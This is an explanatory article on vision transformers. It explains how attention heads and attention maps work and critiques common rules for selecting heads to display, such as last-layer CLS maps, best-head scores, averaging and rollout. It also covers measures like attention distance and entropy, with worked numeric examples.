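# Choosing and interpreting layers and attention heads in vision transformers

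## What layers, heads and attention maps are in a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with the same structure. In every layer, the vectors exchange information through attention heads, which are small computations that run in parallel. For every pair of squares, each head calculates how much information from one should pass to the other. The design comes from language models. ViTs now classify images and supply the visual input for multimodal language models.

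Researchers often study heads because their attention weights can be overlaid on the image as a heat map, which seems to show what the network is using. But a mid-sized ViT has 144 heads and a large one has 384, while a figure in a paper has room for perhaps six, so someone has to choose which ones to show. To judge that choice, readers need to know something about what a head computes and what its heat map leaves out.

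### From an image to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into square patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a trained matrix maps these to a vector of length D, called a patch token. In the Base model, D is also 768. The network then adds a position embedding, a trained vector for each place in the grid, because the layers would otherwise have no information about the order of the patches. Leaving it out of a ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 61.4% on an ImageNet test with five examples per class.

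The model adds a CLS token (for "class") in front of the patch tokens. This extra vector starts with the same learned value for every image and doesn't correspond to any position in the patch grid. In the standard design, the classifier uses only the final state of this token, so any image information that affects the prediction has to reach the CLS token through attention.

Some ViTs summarize the image differently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens and found that this worked about as well once they changed the learning rate. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) lists further variants, such as an average of the CLS token over all layers. It is worth first checking which summary a model uses, because if it is an average over patches, the CLS token's attention does not show where the summary comes from.

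A layer then changes every token in two steps:

z′ = z + MSA(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the set of attention heads, LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Only the attention step moves information between tokens. The attention and MLP steps each add their output to the token's existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The 2021 paper is about language models, but the same description applies to ViTs that normalise before each step, because attention and MLP outputs then go straight into the stream, as *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024)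 points out.

### One head, step by step

Let X hold the normalised tokens, one per row. A head has four trained matrices. Three of them produce queries, keys and values:

Q = X·W_Q, K = X·W_K, V = X·W_V

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

head output = A·V·W_O

The head's internal width, d, is 64 in both the Base model (768 / 12 heads) and the Large model (1024 / 16 heads). The entry A_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so every row adds up to 1 and a head cannot attend to nothing. This is one reason to be wary of attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb a large share of attention from most queries. The last matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

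Textbooks usually describe this differently, with the outputs of all heads set end to end and multiplied by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting the big matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as a plain sum. For token i, the attention step adds

Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^(h) · x_j · W_V^(h) · W_O^(h)

where h runs over heads and j over tokens. The attention weights A determine which tokens a head draws from. The product W_V·W_O determines what it takes from them and in what form it passes that on. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to split a ViT's image summary into the contribution of each head from each patch.

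The split is exact only when the weights A and the normalisation are held at the values computed for one image. A depends on the tokens through a softmax, so the sum can't be used to predict what the head would do with a different image.

### A four-token example

Suppose an image has 2 × 2 patches, there is no CLS token, and the residual stream is four numbers wide. The first two numbers hold the patch's position (−1 or 1 across, −1 or 1 up), the third holds its redness, and the fourth is 0. The top-left patch is slightly red (1), the bottom-right patch is very red (4), and the other two are not red (0). The layer has two heads with d = 2, and we ignore normalisation and the MLP.

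In head 1, each patch's key is its position and its query is twice its position. The top-left patch sits at (−1, 1), so its query is (−2, 2). The dot product of this query is 4 with the patch's own key, 0 with each neighbour's key and −4 with the diagonal patch's key. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 0, 0 and −2.83. The exponentials of these are 16.92, 1, 1 and 0.06, which sum to 18.98. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives attention weights of 0.8915 on the patch itself, 0.0527 on each neighbour and 0.0031 on the diagonal patch.

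Head 2 is the same except that its query has the opposite sign. This reverses the sign of every score, so the diagonal patch, which is the most distant, now receives an attention weight of 0.8915.

Both heads use a W_V that picks out redness. Head 1's W_O puts the result in the third slot and head 2's W_O puts it in the fourth. For the top-left patch, head 1 adds 0.8915 × 1 + 0.0031 × 4 = 0.90, and head 2 adds 0.8915 × 4 + 0.0031 × 1 = 3.57.

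| Patch | Redness | Head 1 adds (slot 3) | Head 2 adds (slot 4) | Token afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 1 | 0.90 | 3.57 | (−1, 1, 1.90, 3.57) |
| Top right | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | (1, 1, 0.26, 0.26) |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | (−1, −1, 0.26, 0.26) |
| Bottom right | 4 | 3.57 | 0.90 | (1, −1, 7.57, 0.90) |

Head 1 mostly amplifies what each token already held. Head 2 adds new information to the top-left token, which now carries a number for the redness of the opposite corner. If head 2's W_O had the opposite sign, the head would subtract 3.57 instead of adding it, and if W_O were zero, it would add nothing. Its attention weights would be identical in all three cases.

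Real models contain heads a bit like these. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViTs from six training methods and found heads in which each token attends almost entirely to its own position. In every model, they also found heads that attend to a position at a fixed offset from the query, such as directly above it.

### How many matrices, and how many pictures

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads. At 224 pixels it processes 197 tokens (196 patches and the CLS token), so a single image produces 144 attention matrices of 197 × 197 entries, or about 5.6 million attention weights. ViT-L has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384 matrices. Using 8-pixel patches raises the token count to 785 and makes each matrix nearly sixteen times as large.

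Papers number layers differently, which affects how they name heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number layers from 1, as do Walmer and colleagues, while *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) numbers them from 0. The last layer of a ViT-L is 24 counting from 1 and 23 counting from 0.

An attention map always shows a reduction of a head's 197 × 197 attention matrix, because the full matrix can't be laid over an image. The most familiar map uses the CLS row, arranging the 196 weights from the CLS token to the patches in the 14 × 14 patch grid. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) made its well-known object outlines this way, from heads in the last layer. An analyst can also map the row of any single patch token, which gives 196 more possible maps per head. Walmer and colleagues centred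 each patch map on its query patch and then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. This shows attention at fixed offsets from the query, which a plain average over queries would blur.

A different reduction runs down the columns. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, map the attention that each token receives:

r(j) = Σ_i A_ij

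This picture can be completely different from what the rows show. In the four-token example, every column of both matrices sums to 1, so the received-attention maps of head 1 and head 2 are flat and identical, even though each token attends to itself in one head and to the opposite corner in the other.

A token's column sum also depends on which queries can attend to it. He et al. trained a 32-layer ViT modeled on Qwen2.5-VL, in which 28 layers restrict attention to separate windows, and the window borders appeared as a grid in its maps.

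Some attention maps combine several heads. For their figures, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Attention Rollout, which averages the weights over all heads in each layer and then multiplies the layers' matrices together. Maps can also be averaged over images. When Walmer and colleagues averaged CLS maps over thousands of photographs, the maps of some models showed a blob in the middle. The researchers attribute this to photographers' habit of centring the object.

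### The training methods that recur

The architecture fixes how many heads there are. What they do depends heavily on training, and the same few methods come up again and again:

- Supervised training uses labelled images and adjusts the network until it predicts the label.
- CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that an image's vector ends up close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.
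- DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses no labels. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same image, and the teacher is a moving average of earlier students. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, traces its successors iBOT and DINOv2, the second of which draws on a large curated image collection.
- MoCo also compares altered views of images, and the network has to recognise which views came from the same picture.
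- MAE and BEiT hide or corrupt part of the image and train the network to reconstruct what is missing. MAE does the reconstruction in a separate decoder, which its users throw away after training, whereas in BEiT the ViT's own later layers do that work.

In MAE and BEiT, the CLS token can be just a placeholder during training, although Walmer and colleagues found that it still picks up meaningful information about the image. CLS attention maps from MAE and DINO therefore show tokens with different roles, even when the layer and head numbers match.

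### Three claims about a head

A claim about an attention head can concern where the head attends, what it writes into the residual stream, or whether the model's output depends on it. These kinds of claim are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

The matrix A is enough to support the claim about where a head attends, provided the analyst collects it over many images and states how they reduced it to maps.

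To determine what the head outputs, we also need the value vectors and W_O. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each token contributes in BERT, a language model, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large attention weights but contributed little, because its transformed vectors were short. Across heads, that token's attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69.

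A vector's length does not fully determine how much it contributes, because contributions can cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors: the attention weight, the length of the transformed vector relative to the layer's output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. In four language models, they ranked tokens by several measures and removed them in the order each measure gave. Raw attention weights were the worst predictor of which removals would hurt the model. The same algebra applies to ViTs, but how much attention weights mislead there has to be tested separately.

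We can measure how much a head contributes without knowing what its output means. Gandelsman and colleagues could compare head outputs with text in CLIP because it maps images and captions into the same vector space. For one head, the best-matching descriptions included a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, which suggests that its output encodes shape. Head outputs can't be compared directly with text in a model that has no text encoder.

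Whether the output depends on a head is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention such as ablation, which replaces the head's output and records what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), which draws mainly on work with language models, argues that attention patterns alone cannot answer it. In the four-token example, if no later layer reads the fourth slot, removing head 2 has no effect, however striking the head's attention map. If a third head writes the same number into the same slot, removing head 2 may change little even though the model uses that number.

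Gandelsman and colleagues add up each head's direct contributions to the final image vector, and they state that this sum leaves out what later layers do with the head's output. An early head can therefore contribute almost nothing directly and still matter a great deal, because later heads use its output.

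## Choosing which layers and heads to inspect

Anyone who shows a few heads out of 144 has followed a selection rule, a procedure for picking which layers and heads to report, whether or not they wrote it down. Some rules fix the choice before anyone sees a map, such as "show every head in the last layer". Under others, the analyst looks at the maps or scores them before deciding which to show. Both kinds can be reasonable, but if we pick a head because it outlines objects, we can't use it to estimate how common such heads are.

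### The last layer, with the CLS token as query

The usual rule for DINO models is to map the attention from the CLS token in the last layer, as Caron and colleagues did to produce their object outlines. One of their figures overlays the attention maps of several heads in different colours, and the heads attend to different objects or parts of a scene.

If a model's summary of an image is the final state of the CLS token, the last layer is the last place where that token takes in information from the patches. The CLS row is the only row of that layer's attention that can affect the summary, because the patch tokens aren't used afterwards. Choosing this layer and row requires no labels, and anyone can repeat the choice.

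A last-layer attention map for the CLS token shows which patch tokens it attends to in the final attention step, but not which parts of the image its final representation depends on. In a 12-layer model, the patch tokens have already exchanged information eleven times by then, so a token from a patch of sky may hold information about the bird next to it. Some bright spots in last-layer maps are also artifacts that have little to do with the patch's content.

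Researchers trust these maps enough to use them in experiments on other models. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested how well classifiers cope when the main object is hidden. The researchers ranked patches by the last-layer CLS attention of a DINO model and blacked out the highest-ranked ones. This isn't circular, since they were testing other models, but the test depends on how well DINO's maps find the object.

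*Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduces LOST, a method that draws a box around one object per photograph. LOST compares the key vectors of the patches in the last layer of a DINO model, without using the CLS token. It starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, on the assumption that an object covers less area than its background, and grows a region from that patch. On VOC07, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, 61.9% of LOST's boxes were correct, against 45.8% for boxes drawn from the best CLS map. So the last layer holds more information about where the object is than its CLS maps show.

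Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that this happens because DINO trains the CLS token to summarise the whole image, so the token has to take in texture and context as well as objects.

Fixing the layer still leaves other choices, such as whether to use keys, queries or values. LOST scored 61.9% on VOC07 with keys, 50.5% with values and 30.8% with queries, all from the same layer of the same model. Siméoni and colleagues chose keys for the method because they scored best.

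### The best head by a ground-truth score

The last layer of a small ViT has six heads, and one way to choose between them is to compare their attention maps with hand-labelled objects. Caron and colleagues used this kind of comparison to argue that DINO's attention matches objects better than a supervised model's does.

"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" compares attention maps with labelled objects in the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set. Each map is reduced to a mask of the highest-attention patches that together hold 60% of the total attention. The mask is scored by its Jaccard similarity to the object, which is the area they share as a percentage of the area they cover together. For ViT-S/16, the small model with 16-pixel patches, an untrained network scored 22.0, a supervised one 27.3 and DINO 45.9. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 21.8, 23.7 and 44.7.

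According to the caption, the masks above these numbers come from the best head of each model. Caron and colleagues do not say in the caption how they picked heads for the scores, and "best" could mean two things.

Suppose we test a model with two heads on a beach photo and a street photo. Head A scores 60 on the beach photo and 20 on the street photo, while head B scores 20 and 60. Each head averages 40, so the best head over the dataset scores 40. If we instead use the labels to pick the best head for each photo, the score is 60. A model whose heads both score 40 on both photos gets 40 either way. Picking a head per image therefore raises the scores of models whose heads differ from each other, and it only works on photos that have labels.

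The closest available evidence is the code that Naseer and colleagues released for a similar test. Their script, *evaluate_segmentation.py*, scores every head on each labelled region of an image and keeps the highest score for that region. It then averages these scores over regions and images. The script therefore uses the ground truth to choose a head separately for each region, so two objects in the same image can get their scores from different heads.

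It is unclear whether Caron and colleagues did the same. Naseer and colleagues report 22.0 for an untrained DeiT-S, which has the same design as ViT-S/16, and this exact match with the DINO table hints at a shared procedure. But the supervised scores differ (29.2 against 27.3), and the example command in the instructions for Naseer and colleagues' published code keeps 90% of the attention instead of 60%. The 45.9 figure is probably the score of a best head of some kind, possibly one chosen separately for each object, so it is not safe to treat it as the score of a typical DINO head.

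On that reading, the gap between 45.9 and 27.3 still shows that at least one of DINO's last-layer heads has a map that fits the object much better than the supervised model's best map. The two scores don't measure the other heads in either model.

Some evidence for the difference doesn't depend on picking a head. LOST joins the keys of all heads in the last layer, and when Siméoni and colleagues ran it on a supervised DeiT, only 16.9% of its boxes were correct. With DINO's ViT-S/16, it scored between 50.7% and 64.0%, depending on the dataset. This comparison also has a weakness, because they designed LOST around how DINO's keys behave. They also point out that DINO's heavier image augmentation, rather than its training objective, might explain the gap.

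### What the other heads in the layer do

To compare LOST with attention maps, Siméoni and colleagues built a baseline called DINO-seg. It takes the CLS attention of one head in the last layer of ViT-S/16, keeps the 60% of patches with the most attention, finds the largest connected region among them and draws a box around it. Caron and colleagues instead kept 60% of the total attention.

The score is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the box is correct. A box is correct if its Jaccard index with some labelled box exceeds 0.5. Siméoni and colleagues report the head that did best over the whole dataset in their main results, and give results for all six heads, numbered from 0, in an appendix.

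| Source of the box | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 0 | 25.9 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| Head 1 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 35.8 |
| Head 2 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| Head 3 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| Head 4 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| Head 5 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| Mean of the six scores (calculated here) | 32.9 | 33.7 | 32.1 |
| Biggest connected region, chosen per image | 38.8 | 45.2 | 28.8 |
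| Highest average overlap, chosen per image | 46.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |

Head 4 scores highest on all three datasets, so its advantage carries over from one collection of photographs to another. On COCO20k, it leads the next head by 6.3 points over 19,817 images. The sampling error of a single score there is about a third of a point, so luck does not explain the lead. These results are good evidence that this model has a head whose attention tends to cover the main object.

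Head 4 is not typical of its layer, though. On VOC07, the six heads score from 21.6 to 45.8, with a mean of 32.9, so a reader who sees only head 4 will overestimate the average head by about 13 points. Head 3 gets fewer than half as many boxes right as head 4.

The ranking below head 4 is less stable. Head 5 comes second on VOC12 with 42.1, close behind head 4, so an analyst using only that dataset might conclude that both heads locate objects. On COCO20k, head 5 falls to fifth place with 26.5, almost level with head 3. Anyone claiming that a head "finds objects" should therefore score it on a second dataset, especially if it isn't the clear winner on the first.

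Reporting the best head makes sense in the original comparison because it made the test stricter. Siméoni and colleagues wanted to show that LOST beats attention maps, and they used the labels to choose the best head for the attention maps. LOST still won by 8.6 to 17.8 points. Choosing the best head this way for one's own method would make a comparison easier to win.

### Choosing a head per image without labels

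The second-to-last row of the table comes from a rule that needs no ground truth. Each of the six heads produces a box for the image. We average each box's overlap with the other five and keep the box with the highest average. Siméoni and colleagues call this HAIoU, for highest average intersection over union. Intersection over union is another name for the Jaccard formula.

For example, suppose boxes A and B overlap by 0.7, A and C by 0.3, and B and C by 0.5. The average overlaps are 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so we keep B.

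HAIoU assumes that heads that find the object will highlight the same region, while heads that miss it will miss in different ways. It beats head 4 by 0.3 points on VOC07 and 1.4 points on VOC12, but loses to it by 1.3 points on COCO20k. It achieves this without labels, even though most of the heads it draws on are individually poor. It can fail when several heads share the same mistake, such as spreading over a large part of the background, because the method then favors that mistake.

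HAIoU is useful for locating objects but less useful for describing heads, because the chosen head can change with every image. If a paper shows HAIoU maps for ten photographs, the figure may contain maps from all six heads and will make the layer look more consistent than any one of its heads is.

### The clearest-looking head

Many analysts choose layers and heads by eye and tend to favor those with compact, easy-to-read maps, but these maps are not necessarily accurate.

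The "biggest connected region" row is a rough test of choosing heads by eye. In DINO-seg, every mask in an image has the same number of patches, so the head with the biggest connected region has the least scattered mask. Choosing that head works nearly as well as using head 4 on VOC12, but on COCO20k it scores 28.8, below the 32.1 expected from picking a head at random. The test is only partial, because an analyst would notice more than the size of the largest region.

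Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) choose a head by eye in *When Geometry Aligns*, where they study the effect of mirroring a network's internal state from left to right. In one experiment, they flip the grid of patch tokens at block 5 of a pretrained ViT-B/16, run the remaining layers, and show the attention map of Head 0 before and after the flip. The attention stays on the same parts of the object but moves to the mirrored position, and they conclude that the flip preserves semantic focus.

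Faramarzi and colleagues explain in an appendix that they show Head 0 because, in a preliminary look, its maps were compact, stable across inputs and concentrated on foreground objects. It would be circular to use the same maps as evidence that attention in this model focuses on objects, because a head with scattered maps would not have been shown. The main text limits its conclusion to "this selected attention field", which is fair. They also correctly note that the procedure can be applied to any other head, but that isn't evidence that the other heads focus on objects too.

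Faramarzi and colleagues didn't select Head 0 for the mirrored movement, and the choice of head doesn't affect it. A standard ViT adds position information once, at the input, so a patch token moved at block 5 keeps its original position information. The attention, normalisation and MLP steps all treat tokens the same way regardless of their place in the grid. Flipping the patch tokens before a layer therefore exactly mirrors the CLS maps of every head in that layer and all later ones, whether the head outlines dogs or attends to scattered bits of grass. Faramarzi and colleagues prove the attention part of this. Only the part of their result about objects depends on which head they chose to show.

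Showing all 12 heads of block 5 would have solved the problem. Choosing the head on one set of images and showing it on another would have helped less, because that would have tested whether Head 0's focus on the foreground is stable, but not whether other heads share it.

### Averaging over heads

Averaging the maps of all heads in a layer removes the need to choose a head and keeps analysts from selecting the one they prefer. The average supports claims about the layer's total attention. For example, if the heads put an average of 30% of their attention on the object, the mean map also puts 30% there.

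An attention map averaged over heads doesn't support claims about any single head, and it can show a pattern that no head has. In the four-token example from the previous section, the top-left patch puts 0.8915 of its attention on itself in head 1 and 0.8915 on the opposite corner in head 2. Each head attends almost entirely to one corner, but the mean gives about 0.447 to each, which makes the layer look as if it compares the two.

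The Jaccard score of the heads' averaged map can be higher or lower than the mean of their individual Jaccard scores, because the analyst thresholds the map after averaging it. The row of mean scores in the LOST table therefore doesn't give DINO-seg's score on an averaged map.

Rawlekar and colleagues object to pooling because, if only some heads in a layer respond to objects, the rest add noise to the average. That is a good objection when the goal is to locate objects, but a description of the whole layer should include those other heads too.

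Averaging maps over images loses different information, because objects appear in different places and the average blurs them. A pattern that stays in the same place remains visible in the average. Naseer and colleagues blacked out the same patches in every image of the ImageNet validation set, then averaged the maps for each head in several layers of a DeiT-B. The early layers attended everywhere, while later ones attended more to the visible patches. Walmer and colleagues compared training methods using averaged maps and found the clearest differences in the middle and late layers, so an analyst who looked only at the last layer would miss some of them.

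### Attention rollout

A mean over heads describes one layer, while attention rollout is meant to trace attention through all the layers. Rollout accounts for the fact that each patch token already contains information from other patches by the time the last layer attends to it.

Let Ā⁽ˡ⁾ be the mean attention matrix over the heads of layer l, and let I be the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Counting layers from 1 to L, rollout computes

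Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = (Ā⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

R = Ã⁽ᴸ⁾ · Ã⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ · … · Ã⁽¹⁾

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries forward each token's existing information. The attention map is the CLS row of R.

Our example model has two layers, two heads per layer and three tokens, in the order CLS, patch 1, patch 2. For simplicity, we round attention weights to 0 or 1. In layer 1, the CLS token and patch 2 attend only to themselves in both heads. Patch 1 attends to itself in head a and to patch 2 in head b, so its attention row, averaged over the two heads, is (0, 0.5, 0.5). In layer 2, the CLS token attends only to patch 1 in both heads.

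Adding the identity and halving gives these rows:

| Row | CLS | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, CLS | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

To get the CLS row of R, we weight the rows of layer 1 by the CLS row of layer 2:

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.75, 0.25) = (0.5, 0.375, 0.125)

Rollout gives patch 2 a score of 0.125, although the CLS token never attends to it directly. A map of the last layer alone would give it 0. Rollout is more accurate in this case because patch 1 took in information from patch 2 in layer 1.

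The main objection to rollout is that it weights all heads equally, so each head in a 12-head layer gets one twelfth of the weight regardless of what it writes. In the example, patch 2 reaches the CLS token only through head b of layer 1. If that head's output matrix were zero, no information from patch 2 would get through, but rollout would still give patch 2 a score of 0.125. If head b instead wrote a very long vector into patch 1 and head a wrote a very short one, patch 2 could dominate what the CLS token receives, but its score would still be 0.125.

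The formula also leaves out the MLPs and gives the residual stream and the attention step equal weight in every layer, though their contributions need not be equal in a real model. Each multiplication replaces the rows of the running product with weighted averages of those rows, so as depth increases, the maps for different query tokens can grow more alike but never less alike.

Rollout can suggest routes by which information might have travelled, but it can't support claims about a particular head, because its first step averages attention across heads.

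### Every head, a random few or the most important

Showing all heads is the only rule that leaves nothing out, and it is easy for one layer, as in the LOST table, which has six numbers per dataset. For a whole ViT-B, a 12 × 12 grid of small maps fits on a page, but it covers only one image, and readers will look at the striking panels first. A single number per head works better at that scale, such as the share of each head's attention that falls on labelled objects. Some of the 144 numbers will look remarkable by chance, so a claim about the highest one needs a correction for the number of comparisons.

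A random sample of heads is a simple alternative when the goal is to show attention maps. Faramarzi and colleagues drew examples for a figure uniformly at random from 105,000 generated images and said so, and the same procedure would work for heads. A random sample gives a fair impression of typical heads but easily misses rare ones. If 14 of a model's 144 heads have some property, a random draw of six heads has a 54% chance of including none of them. Drawing a fixed number of heads from each layer at least ensures that the sample covers the network's full depth.

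Analysts can also rank heads by importance, usually by how much performance drops when they ablate each one. This identifies heads that the model depends on for the tested task, but the ranking may change with another task or dataset. It can also miss heads that duplicate each other's work, and a high rank doesn't mean that the head's attention map explains its importance.

### Selection across all layers in DINOv3

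Recent work on DINOv3, a later model in the DINO line, has moved away from using only the last layer. Object-DINO, a method from Rawlekar and colleagues, automatically sorts the heads from all layers.

For each head, Object-DINO measures how similar the patches' query vectors are to each other, does the same for keys and values, and averages the three sets of similarities into one map. A clustering algorithm then groups heads with similar maps into five clusters, and Object-DINO keeps the cluster that contains the most heads from the final layer. Because the maps compare queries with queries and keys with keys, they are not attention maps. "Object-centric" therefore describes how a head groups the patches, and a head with that label may attend to patches outside the object.

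Across 4,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the chosen cluster often included heads from layers 8 to 10 and most of the 12 heads in the final layer. The supplement to *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* identifies the four final-layer exceptions as heads 5, 6, 7 and 11 of layer 11, counting from 0. In its example, heads 5 and 6 miss parts of a man, while heads 7 and 11 include much of the background. When Rawlekar and colleagues combined the selected heads with TokenCut, an earlier method for finding objects that used only final-layer keys, CorLoc, a measure of how often objects are located correctly, rose by 3.6 to 12.4 points.

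Rawlekar and colleagues find that object-centric heads are most concentrated in the final layer, but this needs care as a description of the network because they identify the object cluster as the one with the most final-layer heads. With 12 heads and five clusters, that cluster must contain at least three final-layer heads, regardless of what the heads do. The result for layers 8 to 10 is more informative because the rule does not favour the middle of the network.

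The choice of five clusters is also weakly supported. Rawlekar and colleagues tried three to ten clusters and chose five because it had the best separation score, but the scores only ranged from 1.717 to 1.737. The other numbers scored almost as well, and using one of them could move heads in or out of the object cluster.

In the same analysis of an MAE model, the selected heads were again spread over several layers, but the maps were noisier and often included background. The 24-layer ViT-L had ten strongly active heads in layer 23, five in layer 22 and one in layer 21, counting from 0. Inspecting only the last two layers of that model would have found 15 of its 16 strongly active heads.

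## Measuring where a head attends

Ranking all 144 heads of a ViT-B, or checking whether six heads shown in a figure are typical, requires reducing each attention matrix to a number or a small picture. Each measure discards most of the matrix, and its values are hard to interpret without knowing what a head with no preference would score. The measures below also use only attention weights, so they leave out how much each token contributes.

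### Attention distance

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced attention distance as a counterpart to the receptive field of a convolutional network, which is the part of the image that can influence one of its units. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, write it out in two steps:

Ã_ij = A_ij / Σ_k A_ik

distance = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j Ã_ij · δ(i, j)

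All the sums run over the N patches only, and δ(i, j) is the distance between the centres of patches i and j. The first step drops the CLS token, which has no position, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This can hide how much attention went to the CLS token. If every patch gives 95% of its attention to the CLS token and 5% to itself, Ã puts 100% on the patch itself and the head scores 0. The dropped share is therefore worth reporting next to the distance.

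A head that attends evenly to every patch of a 14 × 14 grid has an average attention distance of 7.28 patch widths (calculated here, like the other baselines below). The distance depends heavily on the query's position, averaging 5.38 from any of the four central patches and 10.06 from a corner patch. In a plot of this head's distance by query position, patches near the border therefore seem to attend further than the rest. Dividing each query's distance by the uniform value for its position removes this effect.

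A head whose attention does not depend on position would score about 7.28, so a score near that value is not evidence that a head favors distant patches.

Papers also use different units. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measure distance in pixels, on images 224 pixels wide. Walmer and colleagues scale the grid to a 1 × 1 square, and Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by the distance between opposite corner patches. A head that attends equally to every patch would score 116 pixels, 0.52 image widths or 0.40 of the corner-to-corner distance.

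The baseline changes how we read some published values. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small ViT with an 8 × 8 grid on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. With light image augmentation, the minimum distance was 0.316. Uniform attention on that grid gives 0.42, so even the most local head spread its attention widely. With a stronger training recipe, the minimum fell to 0.008, or 0.08 patch widths. The nearest other patch is one patch width away, so at most 8% of this head's attention to patches can go to patches other than the query. A head that attended evenly to the 3 × 3 block around the query would score about 0.11. "Local attention" at 0.008 therefore means that a patch attends almost entirely to itself, whereas a convolutional filter also gathers information from its neighbours.

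### Two heads with the same distance

Suppose the query is the patch in the sixth row and sixth column. Head A puts half its weight on the query and half on the patch six rows down and eight columns to the right, ten patch widths away. Head B spreads its weight evenly over the twelve patches that are exactly five patch widths away. Both heads have a mean attention distance of 5 patch widths for this query, though head A puts no weight on patches at that distance.

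Entropy separates them. For query i, it is

H_i = −Σ_j Ã_ij · ln Ã_ij

and the head's entropy is the average over queries. Head A has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), while head B has ln 12, or 2.48. Taking the exponential turns these back into an effective number of patches, 2 and 12. The maximum over 196 patches is ln 196, about 5.28 nats, which a head reaches when it attends evenly to everything.

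Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide entropy by its maximum, which puts head A at 0.13 and head B at 0.47. This scale is easy to misread because it is logarithmic. A head that attends evenly to one row of 14 patches covers 7% of the image but scores 0.5.

Entropy doesn't depend on where the patches are, so shuffling them around the grid wouldn't change it. Santiago Toledo and Martínez therefore plot it against distance, which separates heads focused on a neighbouring patch from heads focused on a far corner.

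Distance and entropy together can still fail to distinguish two heads. Suppose head B splits its attention equally between two patches, one five to the left of the query and one five to the right. Both heads then have an average distance of 5 and an entropy of 0.69. Neither measure reflects the differences in direction or in the spread of distances (0 and 10 in head A, always 5 in head B).

Likewise, a claim that a head gathers global information needs high entropy as well as a long attention distance. A head that puts all its attention on one patch ten steps away has a long distance but takes in only that patch. The usual reading of distance would still count this head as global. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (Riaz and Smeaton, 2025) uses that reading in its study of BEiT, taking short distances to mean that a head gathers local information and long ones to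 mean that it gathers global information.

### Attention by relative offset

To keep direction, we can average attention by where the attended patch lies relative to the query:

M(Δ) = (1/n_Δ) Σ_i Ã_(i, i+Δ)

Here Δ is an offset, such as "one patch to the left", and the sum covers the n_Δ queries for which the patch at that offset lies inside the grid. The result is a picture centred on the query. If head A behaved the same way for every query where the grid allowed it, its picture would show one spot at the centre and one to the lower right. The two-patch version of head B would show a spot on each side of the centre.

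Walmer and colleagues made query-centred maps of this kind. Besides the self-attending and fixed-offset heads, they found heads that attend to a soft blob around the query and heads that attend to a blob stretched along a row or column. In some of the larger models, they also found fixed offsets along a diagonal.

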